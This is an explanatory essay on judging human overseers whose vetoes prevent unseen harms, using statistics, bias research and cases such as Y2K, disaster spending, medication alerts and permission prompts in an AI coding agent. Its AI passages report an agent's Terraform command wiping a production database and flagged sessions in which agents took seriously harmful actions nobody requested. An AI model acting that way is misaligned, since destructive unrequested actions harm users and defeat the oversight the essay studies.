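# Judging human overseers when the harms they prevented can never be observed

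## What a blocked action leaves unknown

Many institutions employ overseers, people with the power to approve or block a proposed action before it takes effect. A veto is an overseer's decision to block one, as when a fraud analyst declines a payment, a judge denies bail, or a reviewer refuses a command that an AI agent has asked to run. Some laws now require human oversight, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This definition is sensible but hard to apply because it requires counting harms that never took place.

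Claude Code, a tool made by Anthropic, lets an AI model write and run code on a developer's machine, and it can ask the developer for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the developer chooses "No", an organisation that collects usage logs receives an event with the time, the name of the function the model tried to use, the decision "reject" and a code meaning that a person refused at the prompt. The event also includes the text of the command if an administrator has switched on detailed logging. Only a command that runs produces a further event, which records its duration, whether it succeeded and any error.

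*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post by the engineer Alexey Grigorev on the blog alexeyondata, describes how an AI agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure, and wiped the live systems behind an online course platform. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the automation to erase the real system when it should only have cleaned up duplicates. If a colleague had refused the command, the log would contain one rejection, and the team might have complained about a delay to routine housekeeping. Reading the command afterwards would not have shown whether the refusal prevented any harm, since the same clean-up would have been harmless on a correctly configured laptop.

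Each decision by an overseer has one of four results, depending on whether the overseer allowed or blocked the action and whether the action would cause harm if allowed.

| | Action harmful if allowed | Action harmless if allowed | What people see afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer blocks** | Prevented harm | Wrong veto | Nothing happens, in both cases |
| **Overseer approves** | Missed harm | Correct approval | Harm in one case, none in the other |

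Later events cannot show whether a veto was right, because a correct veto and a mistaken one leave the same log entry, and in both cases the blocked action has no effects to observe. Most approvals can eventually be judged by their results, although some harms surface late and some are never traced back to the person who approved the action.

### Selective labels

Statisticians say that data have selective labels when the true outcome is known only for the cases that somebody allowed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, adds lending and hiring.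 A lender sees repayment only on the loans it made, and an employer sees job performance only from the people it hired. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and social media moderation.

D'Amour met the problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted a statistical model to help with very small loans. Human loan officers had decided all the past applications. Where the model was stricter than the officer, the company could check the model's prediction, because the officer had made the loan and the borrower had repaid or defaulted. Where the model was more lenient, there had been no loan, so there was no outcome to check. Anyone who supervises an overseer is in much the same position, because the data show excessive leniency but not excessive strictness.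 D'Amour points out that in lending, the visible error (a loan that goes bad) mostly hurts the lender, while the invisible one (refusing someone who would have repaid) mostly hurts the applicant. A lender that looks only at its own losses therefore has little reason to look for mistaken refusals.

An evaluator can estimate how blocked actions would have turned out from the outcomes of similar approved ones, but the estimate may be wrong if the overseer knew something that the file lacks, such as a defendant's manner in court or a colleague's warning. For that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible answers. To give a single figure, its analysis must assume that the recorded facts account for which actions were approved and that every kind of case had some chance of approval.

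When all overseers block the same kind of action, there is no chance of observing what it would have led to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If courts never release such defendants, no dataset will show what would have happened if they had. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' verdict as the true outcome wherever experts consistently refuse. This may be reasonable for training a prediction model, but it can't be used to evaluate the experts, because it assumes that they were right.

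### Five overseers and their records

Three rates help quantify the problem. The base rate is the share of proposed actions that would be harmful if allowed. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the overseer blocks, and the wrong-veto rate is the share of harmless proposals blocked.

Suppose five overseers each review 1,000 proposals, 20 of which would cause harm (a base rate of 2%). Their employer does not know how many are harmful. One overseer approves everything and another blocks everything. A third blocks 50 proposals at random and so, on average, catches one harmful proposal. A fourth, who is skilled, also blocks 50 but catches 15. The fifth blocks only two proposals, both clearly harmful. For simplicity, assume that every missed harm comes to light. Some players of a browser game about approving an AI agent's commands did behave like the first two overseers. *Humans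 missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports that 7% of players approved every command and that others caught every threat partly by blocking everything.

| Overseer | Really: prevented harms | Really: wrong vetoes | Really: missed harms | Really: correct approvals | Record: blocked | Record: harms seen | Prevented harms that would fit the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
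| Approves all | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Blocks all | 20 | 980 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 1,000 |
| Blocks 50 at random | 1 | 49 | 19 | 931 | 50 | 19 | 0 to 50 |
| Skilled, blocks 50 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 945 | 50 | 5 | 0 to 50 |
| Blocks 2 certain cases | 2 | 0 | 18 | 980 | 2 | 18 | 0 to 2 |

The limits in the last column come from assuming first that every blocked action was harmless, then that every one was harmful. D'Amour describes statisticians using the same method to set limits on how well an untried AI system would perform. The skilled overseer blocked 50 actions and missed 5 harms, so the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 91% (50 of 55 harms). This uncertainty grows with the number of vetoes, and the record is complete only for an overseer who never blocks anything. Ranking overseers by observed harms would nonetheless put the one who blocks everything first.

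The record can still show which overseer prevented more harm if the employer knows that both received the same number of harmful proposals. The random blocker and the skilled overseer each issued 50 vetoes, but 19 harms followed from the random blocker's approvals and only 5 from the skilled overseer's, so under that condition the skilled overseer prevented 14 more. Economists have applied similar reasoning to radiologists whose patients were alike on average. If the numbers of harmful proposals might differ, the inference fails. Another overseer might receive 1,000 proposals of which only 5 are harmful, approve all 5, and block 50 harmless ones. This overseer would have prevented no harm but would have the same record as the skilled overseer, with 50 proposals blocked and 5 harms observed.

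### How likely harm must be to justify a veto

Full knowledge of the outcomes would still leave open whether the skilled overseer's 35 wrong vetoes were too many. The answer depends on what each error costs. Let Cf be the cost of a wrong veto and Cm the cost of a missed harm, and let p be the probability that the action is harmful, given everything the overseer can see. A veto costs Cf if the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf. An approval costs Cm if the action is harmful, so its expected cost is p × Cm. The veto is the cheaper choice when p × Cm is greater than (1 − p) × Cf. Solving for p gives the rule:

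block when p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

An overseer's threshold is how likely harm must seem before that overseer blocks an action, and the best threshold is the right-hand side of the rule. If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrong veto, the best threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Wei derives the same rule in terms of approval, where the overseer accepts an action when the probability of a good outcome exceeds a cut-off set by the relative sizes of gain and loss. In this example, the cut-off is about 98%.

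With a threshold this low, an overseer who blocks an action with a 3% chance of harm has decided correctly, even though the action would have been harmless 97 times in 100. A "wrong veto" is therefore one that blocked a harmless action, which is little evidence that the overseer judged badly. Seven in ten of the skilled overseer's vetoes were wrong in that sense. The overseer who blocked two certain cases had no wrong vetoes but let 18 harms through, which at these costs suggests a threshold set much too high. The base rate in this example is almost exactly at the best threshold, so someone who could not tell the proposals apart would do about equally well by approving everything or blocking everything.

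The formula needs a value for Cf, which selective labels also make hard to estimate. Wei notes that the cost of a rejection is "unknowable" when it depends on an outcome nobody observes, and sets it to zero for lack of a better value. An organisation that never learns which of its vetoes were wrong will also struggle to learn how much the wrong ones harmed it.

The overseer also has trouble learning. Wei analyzes a simplified model in which all cases are alike, the chance of a good outcome is initially unknown, and only approvals reveal anything about it. If later rewards count for less, the best policy is to approve fairly freely at first, because each approval brings information, and to become stricter as outcomes accumulate. Once the policy starts rejecting cases, it never stops, because no new outcomes arrive that could change it. Similarly, a real overseer who always blocks a type of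 request they distrust sees no new outcomes that could change their mind, even if the distrust began with a few unlucky cases.

### Sensitivity

The threshold concerns readiness to block. Sensitivity is how well an overseer tells harmful proposals from harmless ones, whatever that readiness may be. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. In the simplest version, each proposal gives the overseer an impression of danger of some strength. Harmful proposals give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer blocks whatever exceeds a certain strength. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations, and the formula for estimating it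 is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-veto rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z of 50% is 0, and z of 84% is about 1.

The skilled overseer blocks 15 of 20 harmful proposals (75%, z = 0.67) and 35 of 980 harmless ones (3.6%, z = −1.80). The difference between the two z-scores, d′, is about 2.5. The random blocker vetoes the same number of proposals but stops 5% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, so its d′ is zero.

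A companion figure, the criterion, shows where the overseer's threshold for blocking lies. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on testing how well people use AI, defines it as minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. Lower numbers mean a greater readiness to block. The skilled overseer's criterion is 0.56, so this overseer leans towards approval. If the impressions from both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the overseer blocks only once the chance of harm reaches about 8%. That threshold is too high when a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrong veto. With the same sensitivity and the best threshold, the overseer would block about 125 proposals and catch 18 of the 20 harmful ones. This would prevent three more harms but add some 70 wrong vetoes, and a manager who looked only at the number of refusals would probably think the overseer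 had got worse.

Sensitivity and threshold can change independently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models play the overseer, hypothesizes that longer accounts of how a recommendation came about make overseers more likely to reject sound work without necessarily making them worse at spotting flawed work. Sensitivity also depends on more than the overseer's ability, so a low d′ may be due to a bad screen or a missing log. Gaube and colleagues argue that successful monitoring depends on whether the relevant cues reach the overseer and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

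The calculation of d′ fails for an overseer with a rate of 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* adopts, adds one half to each count and one to each total. In the five-overseer example, it produces a d′ of about 1.3 for the person who approves everything and about −1.3 for the person who blocks everything, although neither distinguishes harmful proposals from harmless ones. This happens because the cases are imbalanced, and half a case matters far more when added to 20 harmful proposals than to 980 harmless ones. A more basic problem is that the catch rate and the wrong-veto rate both depend on the true status of the proposals the overseer blocked, so nobody can compute d′ from an ordinary record. Computing it requires cases whose status somebody knows by other means. Those cases must include harmless ones,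 because an overseer who blocks everything would get full marks on a test that scores only catches. The same work warns that such a test rewards suspicion.

### When harm is rare

In many jobs, a base rate of 2% would be alarmingly high. Suppose that only 1 proposal in 10,000 would cause harm. An overseer who approves 1,000 proposals without reading them has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of a clean record, because none of the proposals was harmful. An overseer who catches 75% of harmful proposals has about a 97.5% chance of a clean record. A clean record is therefore only 1.08 times as likely from the skilled overseer as from the one who reads nothing, and an employer who was unsure which of the two it had hired should be nearly as unsure after seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm from the overseer who approves everything, the employer would have to wait for about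 30,000 proposals.

Vetoes also become harder to interpret. If the skilled overseer's catch rate and wrong-veto rate stay the same, about 36 in every 1,000 proposals are still vetoed, but only about one veto in 480 prevents a harm, down from three in ten at the base rate of 2%. An auditor with perfect hindsight who reviewed 100 of these vetoes would most likely find that all of them had stopped something harmless, even though the overseer's ability to tell harmful proposals from harmless ones had not changed.

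However, the overseer should need stronger evidence to block a proposal when only 1 in 10,000 is harmful. If a missed harm is still 50 times as bad as a wrong veto, the best threshold for blocking remains a 2% chance of harm. To reach it, what the overseer sees must be about 200 times as likely to come from a harmful proposal as from a harmless one, whereas a ratio of about 1 was enough at a base rate of 2%. (If the rare harm is also far graver, and one missed harm is as bad as 10,000 wrong vetoes, the ratio falls back to about 1.) With the skilled overseer's sensitivity and the original 50-to-1 weighting, the best policy blocks roughly one proposal in 2,600. An overseer who follows this policy perfectly has about a two-in-three chance of blocking nothing in 1,000 proposals, which is the same record as an overseer who approves everything unread.

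## How people rate those who prevented a harm

Managers, voters and the public rate overseers even when they cannot tell from the record which vetoes prevented harm. Researchers have found systematic errors in such ratings, mostly by studying elections and laboratory experiments in which participants judged doctors, gamblers and project managers.

### Two paradoxes of prevention

In 1981, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which most cases of a disease come from the many people at low or moderate risk because few people are at high risk. For example, older mothers are more likely to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but where most women have children young, most babies with the condition are born to younger mothers.

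Suppose 10,000 people have a 10% chance of an illness and 990,000 people have a 1% chance. About 1,000 high-risk people and 9,900 low-risk people will fall ill. A measure that cuts everyone's risk by a fifth prevents nearly 2,200 cases, nine in ten of them among low-risk people, yet each low-risk person's chance falls only from 1% to 0.8%. As Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* explains, a policy can greatly benefit a population while doing little for any one member. Trust the Evidence's *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine* cites a meta-analysis of statins in which 138 people had to take the drug for five years to prevent one death.

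In the preparedness paradox, people act against a danger, little harm follows, and observers wrongly conclude that the danger was never serious. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people questioned restrictions because the predicted spread had not occurred. Commentators often called this the prevention paradox, although it has little to do with Rose's idea of that name.

Only the preparedness paradox concerns credit for a veto. After a veto, an observer sees no harm and must decide whether there was any danger. Rose's paradox doesn't involve this uncertainty, because researchers can measure a statin's effect by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. The benefit to each person would be small even if everyone knew its exact size.

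Rose's paradox helps explain why an overseer might get little thanks even for a veto that certainly prevented harm. When a fraud analyst declines a payment, one customer bears all the inconvenience. If the bank passes on what it saves, millions of customers pay slightly lower charges, but the difference is too small for any of them to notice.

### The Year 2000 repairs

The best-known example of the preparedness paradox may be the effort to fix computer programs before the year 2000. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing them. Few serious failures occurred on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated.

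The calm alone does not justify that conclusion. Suppose someone thought it 50% likely that unrepaired computers would cause widespread failures, and 90% likely that repairs would prevent those failures if the danger was real. A quiet New Year was then 90% likely if the danger was real and certain if it was not, so seeing one should lower this person's estimate that the danger was real only from 50% to about 47%. Someone who forgets about the repairs would expect a real danger to have caused failures, and would wrongly treat the calm as strong evidence that there was no danger. The calm does not prove that the repairs worked either, since it was slightly more likely if there was no danger.

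Computers that nobody repaired provide better evidence that the Y2K date fault could do harm. In 2000, the fault caused a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less on Y2K repairs than the United States or Britain and also had few serious failures. These countries may have relied less on old custom-built programs. They also benefited from repairs paid for elsewhere, because they bought software that suppliers had already corrected. The comparison is still more informative than the lack of failures alone, because it shows what happened where people did less. It suggests that the heavy spenders fixed many systems that could have waited until something broke, though it doesn't show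 that the danger was imaginary. The repairs were probably like the vetoes of a cautious overseer, some of which prevent harm and many of which are wrong.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, but not for disaster preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal spending over the previous three years, and controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

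An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the president's party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a further test ruled out that voters rewarded both kinds of spending equally.

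The preparedness spending that voters ignored was valuable. Nobody can observe the flood damage that a levee prevented, so Healy and Malhotra estimated the benefit by checking whether counties suffered less damage after spending more on preparedness. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending prevented $49.4 million of damage, or about $7 for each dollar spent. Including later years, after allowing for interest and the ageing of the works, raised the figure to about $15. These are averages, and the next project might save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

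Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for the voters' indifference, including that people cannot see what a disaster would have done without the preparation. Their data do not separate that reason from the others, and one result suggests that it is not the whole explanation. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, won no detectable votes even though people could see its benefits. Voters may mostly reward money that reaches them personally, which is closer to Rose's point about thinly spread benefits than to the preparedness paradox. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that reached them personally.

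A disaster can make people value protection for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of the city's residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys' questions differed, so the true fall may be smaller.

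Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief, and respondents knew that any increase meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

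The two findings are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief follows an event already in the news, whereas a finished levee may get no coverage. Healy and Malhotra report that in counties that took part in Project Impact, a well-publicised federal preparedness programme, the change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to them than elsewhere. This hints that voters reward prevention they hear about, though other differences between the counties might explain it. Politicians may also underestimate the demand for prevention. Legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor.

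The survey suggests that managers might give overseers more credit for vetoes if they heard about the vetoes and the reasons for them. But unlike a manager reading about a veto, the survey's respondents had little reason to wonder whether there was a disaster to prevent, because the questionnaire defined disaster prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster".

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

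Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the evaluator knows everything the decision-maker knew. An evaluator who knows less can reasonably take the result into account. For example, a manager who cannot tell what an overseer saw on the screen may fairly treat a missed harm as some evidence of carelessness. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told participants the odds the decision-maker had faced so that they would not have this reason to consider the result.

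In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life by five years if it succeeded, but 8% of patients died from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings were also higher when the outcome was good.

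*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. The original students had seen both outcomes at different points in the questionnaire, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers. In the replication, each person saw only one outcome, as a manager usually would. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Doctors and patients received nearly equal ratings after a success, but after a failure doctors received 0.45 and patients 0.90. Overseers also decide on behalf of others, so they too may get more blame than people who take the same risk for themselves.

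Unlike the students, most people in the replication thought that outcomes should count. The bias was also present among the 44 who did not, which suggests that telling evaluators to ignore outcomes may not be enough. Some organisations hide outcomes from reviewers instead.

Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither study included people who learned no outcome, so it is unclear how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them. This limits what the studies can show about vetoes, because an evaluator normally never learns what a blocked action would have done.

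Baron and Hershey's third experiment comes closer to a veto. Forty students rated people's choices between two options, knowing what the rejected option would have paid. In one case a man took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Across all such cases, the result of the rejected option changed the ratings by about 5 points. This was half the effect of a result that occurred. An overseer who blocks an action also turns down a gamble. A manager who later learns that the action would have been harmless will probably think less of the veto, even if the risk justified it.

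People sometimes reward caution for its own sake. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray could have raised the chance to no more than about 17%, so it could not have changed the decision. Students rated doctors who ordered the X-ray 11.2 when the woman turned out to have cancer and 16.8 when she did not. They rated doctors who rightly skipped it −9.3 and −1.0. An evaluator might likewise give an overseer credit for a pointless veto because it looks careful. However, a veto also stops someone's work, and that person is likely to complain.

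Hindsight bias affects the evaluator's estimate of the odds. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, summarised by Baron and Hershey, people read a scenario and learned how it ended. They then estimated how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who did not know it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who had not been told the ending. Baron and Hershey kept this bias out of their experiments by telling participants the odds, but a manager who reviews an overseer's decision rarely has them, so hindsight bias and outcome bias can both affect the review.

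A small shift in the estimated odds can reverse the verdict on a decision. Suppose the best threshold for blocking an action is again a 2% chance of harm, and an overseer rightly blocks an action with a 3% chance. Nothing happens, and the manager comes to believe the chance was only 1%, so the veto looks like a mistake. Now suppose the overseer rightly approves an action with a 1% chance of harm, and the harm occurs. The manager remembers the danger as obvious, so the approval looks like a mistake too.

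### Near-misses and lucky approvals

A near-miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. When an overseer approves a dangerous action that happens to turn out well, the log shows the same result as it would for a safe one. If the laptop in the Terraform accident had been configured correctly, nobody would have noticed the risk in the clean-up command.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants gave similar ratings for the near-miss and the success, but significantly different ratings for the failure. Experience in an organisation that manages dangerous missions was apparently not enough to make people treat a near-miss as a warning.

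In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of a near-miss later chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew of it felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. People underestimate later dangers when they see a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost occurred.

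Managers could read a veto in the same two ways. They may conclude that nothing was wrong if they see only a rejected command and a delay, but may recognise a near-disaster if they also see which live system the command would have deleted, and why. No experiment described here tested this with vetoes, but it would fit Gilens and colleagues' finding that people reward prevention when they hear about it.

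### The direction of the error

These studies suggest that someone who judges each case by its outcome will usually undervalue vetoes relative to approvals. Suppose one overseer blocks 100 actions, each with a 3% chance of harm, and another approves the same 100. With the best threshold still at 2%, blocking is the better policy. But on average 97 of the approvals end well, while every veto causes a delay and has no visible benefit. An evaluator who compared the overseers case by case would therefore prefer the approver in about 97 cases.

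In the other three cases, evaluators make the opposite error. Harm has occurred and hindsight makes it look predictable, so they blame the person who approved the action more than the known risk justified. An overseer who expects such blame may start to block too many actions, as regulators might when they fear visible errors. Managers undervalue vetoes most when harm is rare and they review decisions individually, because almost every approval they look at has ended well.

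Learning what the blocked actions would have done does not remove the bias. If managers react as Baron and Hershey's students did to the rejected gambles, they will rate the overseer lower for most of the 97 vetoes that stopped something harmless, even though blocking was the right decision each time.

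## What approval rates and review times can show

Many systems that ask a person for permission record how often the person agrees, and some record how long each answer takes. Employers can collect these figures cheaply. Outcome bias and hindsight bias do not distort them, because nobody has to judge how a decision turned out. But they describe only what the overseer did, and an employer needs other facts to work out how much harm the overseer prevented.

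### Approvals in a coding agent

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts reflexively, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It published these figures when announcing that an automated classifier would take over the checks by default on several subscription plans, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of manual review.

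An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show carelessness. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, an overseer who never made a mistake would approve 99.9% of all prompts, a higher rate than Claude Code's users have.

The 39% figure is also hard to interpret, because a developer may reject a harmless plan for using the wrong software library, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans would have caused harm. The figure does show that users are willing to refuse the agent, so a general reluctance to say no can't explain why they reject so few prompts.

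An average can also hide large differences between users. If everyone saw the same number of prompts, a 3% rejection rate could mean that each user refused 3 prompts in 100, or that 97 users in 100 approved everything and the other 3 refused everything.

The 97% also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. If only four in ten of an agent's actions produced a prompt, users who rejected 3% of prompts would be stopping 1.2% of actions. If standing rules mostly remove routine prompts, the remaining ones will be riskier on average, and the rejection rate may rise even if users are no more careful.

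Anthropic has some evidence that users approve harmful actions. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. We can't calculate what share of harmful actions users catch from this figure, because flagged sessions are not typical and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users blocked.

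### What a veto rate rules out

A veto rate does limit the catch rate if the employer knows the base rate. Suppose an overseer reviews N proposals, the veto rate is v and the base rate is b. There are then v × N vetoes and b × N harmful proposals. Even if every veto stopped something harmful, the overseer caught no more than v × N of the harmful proposals. Dividing by b × N gives the limit:

catch rate ≤ v / b

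With a veto rate of 3% and a base rate of 0.1%, v / b is 30, which doesn't limit the catch rate because a catch rate can't exceed 1. With the same veto rate and a base rate of 10%, the catch rate is at most 30%. The table applies the same reasoning to 1,000 proposals, of which the overseer blocks 30.

| Base rate | Harmful proposals | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest possible wrong vetoes | Fewest possible missed harms |
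|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 29 | 0 |
| 3% | 30 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 100 | 30% | 0 | 70 |

If an overseer vetoes 30 of 1,000 proposals and only 0.1% of the proposals are harmful, at least 29 of the vetoes were wrong, and the overseer may or may not have caught the one harmful proposal. If 3% are harmful, the same 30 vetoes could come from an overseer who made no mistakes or from one who blocked 30 harmless proposals and approved all 30 harmful ones. If harmful proposals are much more common than vetoes, the overseer must have missed many of them.

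In the five-overseer example, the base rate was 2%. The random blocker caught 5% of the harmful proposals and the skilled overseer caught 75%, but both blocked 5% of all proposals, so the employer learns nothing about either from the limit. The overseer who blocked two certain cases had a veto rate of 0.2%, which makes the limit 10%. An employer who knew the base rate could tell that this overseer had missed at least 18 of the 20 harms, without tracing any of them.

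An employer could estimate the base rate by asking experts to examine a random sample of all proposals, including the approved ones. The employer would learn something about the catch rate only if the base rate turned out to be higher than the veto rate. Sampling is practical only where harmful proposals are fairly common. At a base rate of 0.1%, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 proposals would contain no harmful ones. Requiring more vetoes would not help either, because a quota would raise the upper limit on the catch rate but not necessarily the catch rate itself.

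### Overridden medication alerts

Research on hospital prescribing shows that an approval rate may reveal little about the quality of the approvals. When a doctor enters a prescription, software may warn about an allergy, a clash with another drug or a dose that is unsafe for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which amounts to approving the order. Unlike most overseers, these doctors review their own proposals.

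*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists, physicians or nurses checked the overrides against patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney alerts. The study's reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have seen almost no difference between the two kinds of alert.

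Differences between doctors' override rates can be equally uninformative. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that the 25 heaviest overriders dismissed 95.0% of their kidney alerts, while less frequent overriders dismissed 78.9%. The less frequent overriders' decisions were only slightly more likely to be appropriate. The heaviest overriders would still make more bad overrides per 100 alerts, because they override more often.

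Reviewers in that study judged 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate, more than twice the share that Nanji and colleagues found for kidney alerts. The two studies covered the same three years and had almost the same override rate for these alerts, so the gap may come from different criteria or samples. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, but another panel might apply a different standard.

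An override judged inappropriate also did not necessarily cause harm, since a patient may tolerate a risky dose. Poly and colleagues found only five studies that examined adverse drug effects, but all five reported that inappropriate overrides increased them.

A high override rate can be correct when most of the alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 (7.3%) of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, in a sample covering 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden nearly 93% of them. The researchers chose these drugs because they expected the alerts to be less relevant, so the figure does not apply to medication alerts in general.

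The sample included 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden. Even if all 28 relevant alerts were among these, the doctors accepted at least 154 irrelevant ones. A study that examined only overrides would have missed these errors.

### How long a decision takes

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to review claims. An algorithm flagged tests and treatments that were not on a list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that in two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

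Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said its system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them.

At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read five words in 1.2 seconds. Because 1.2 seconds is an average, the doctors could have reviewed some claims carefully, but not many. At that average, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a proper review takes at least four minutes, the doctors could have properly reviewed at most 1,500 claims in that time, or 0.5% of the total. More generally, the share of cases that overseers read cannot exceed the average time per case divided by the shortest time needed to read one.

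An employer can make a similar calculation without timing individual decisions. One Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if the doctor worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, he or she spent an average of less than ten seconds on each claim.

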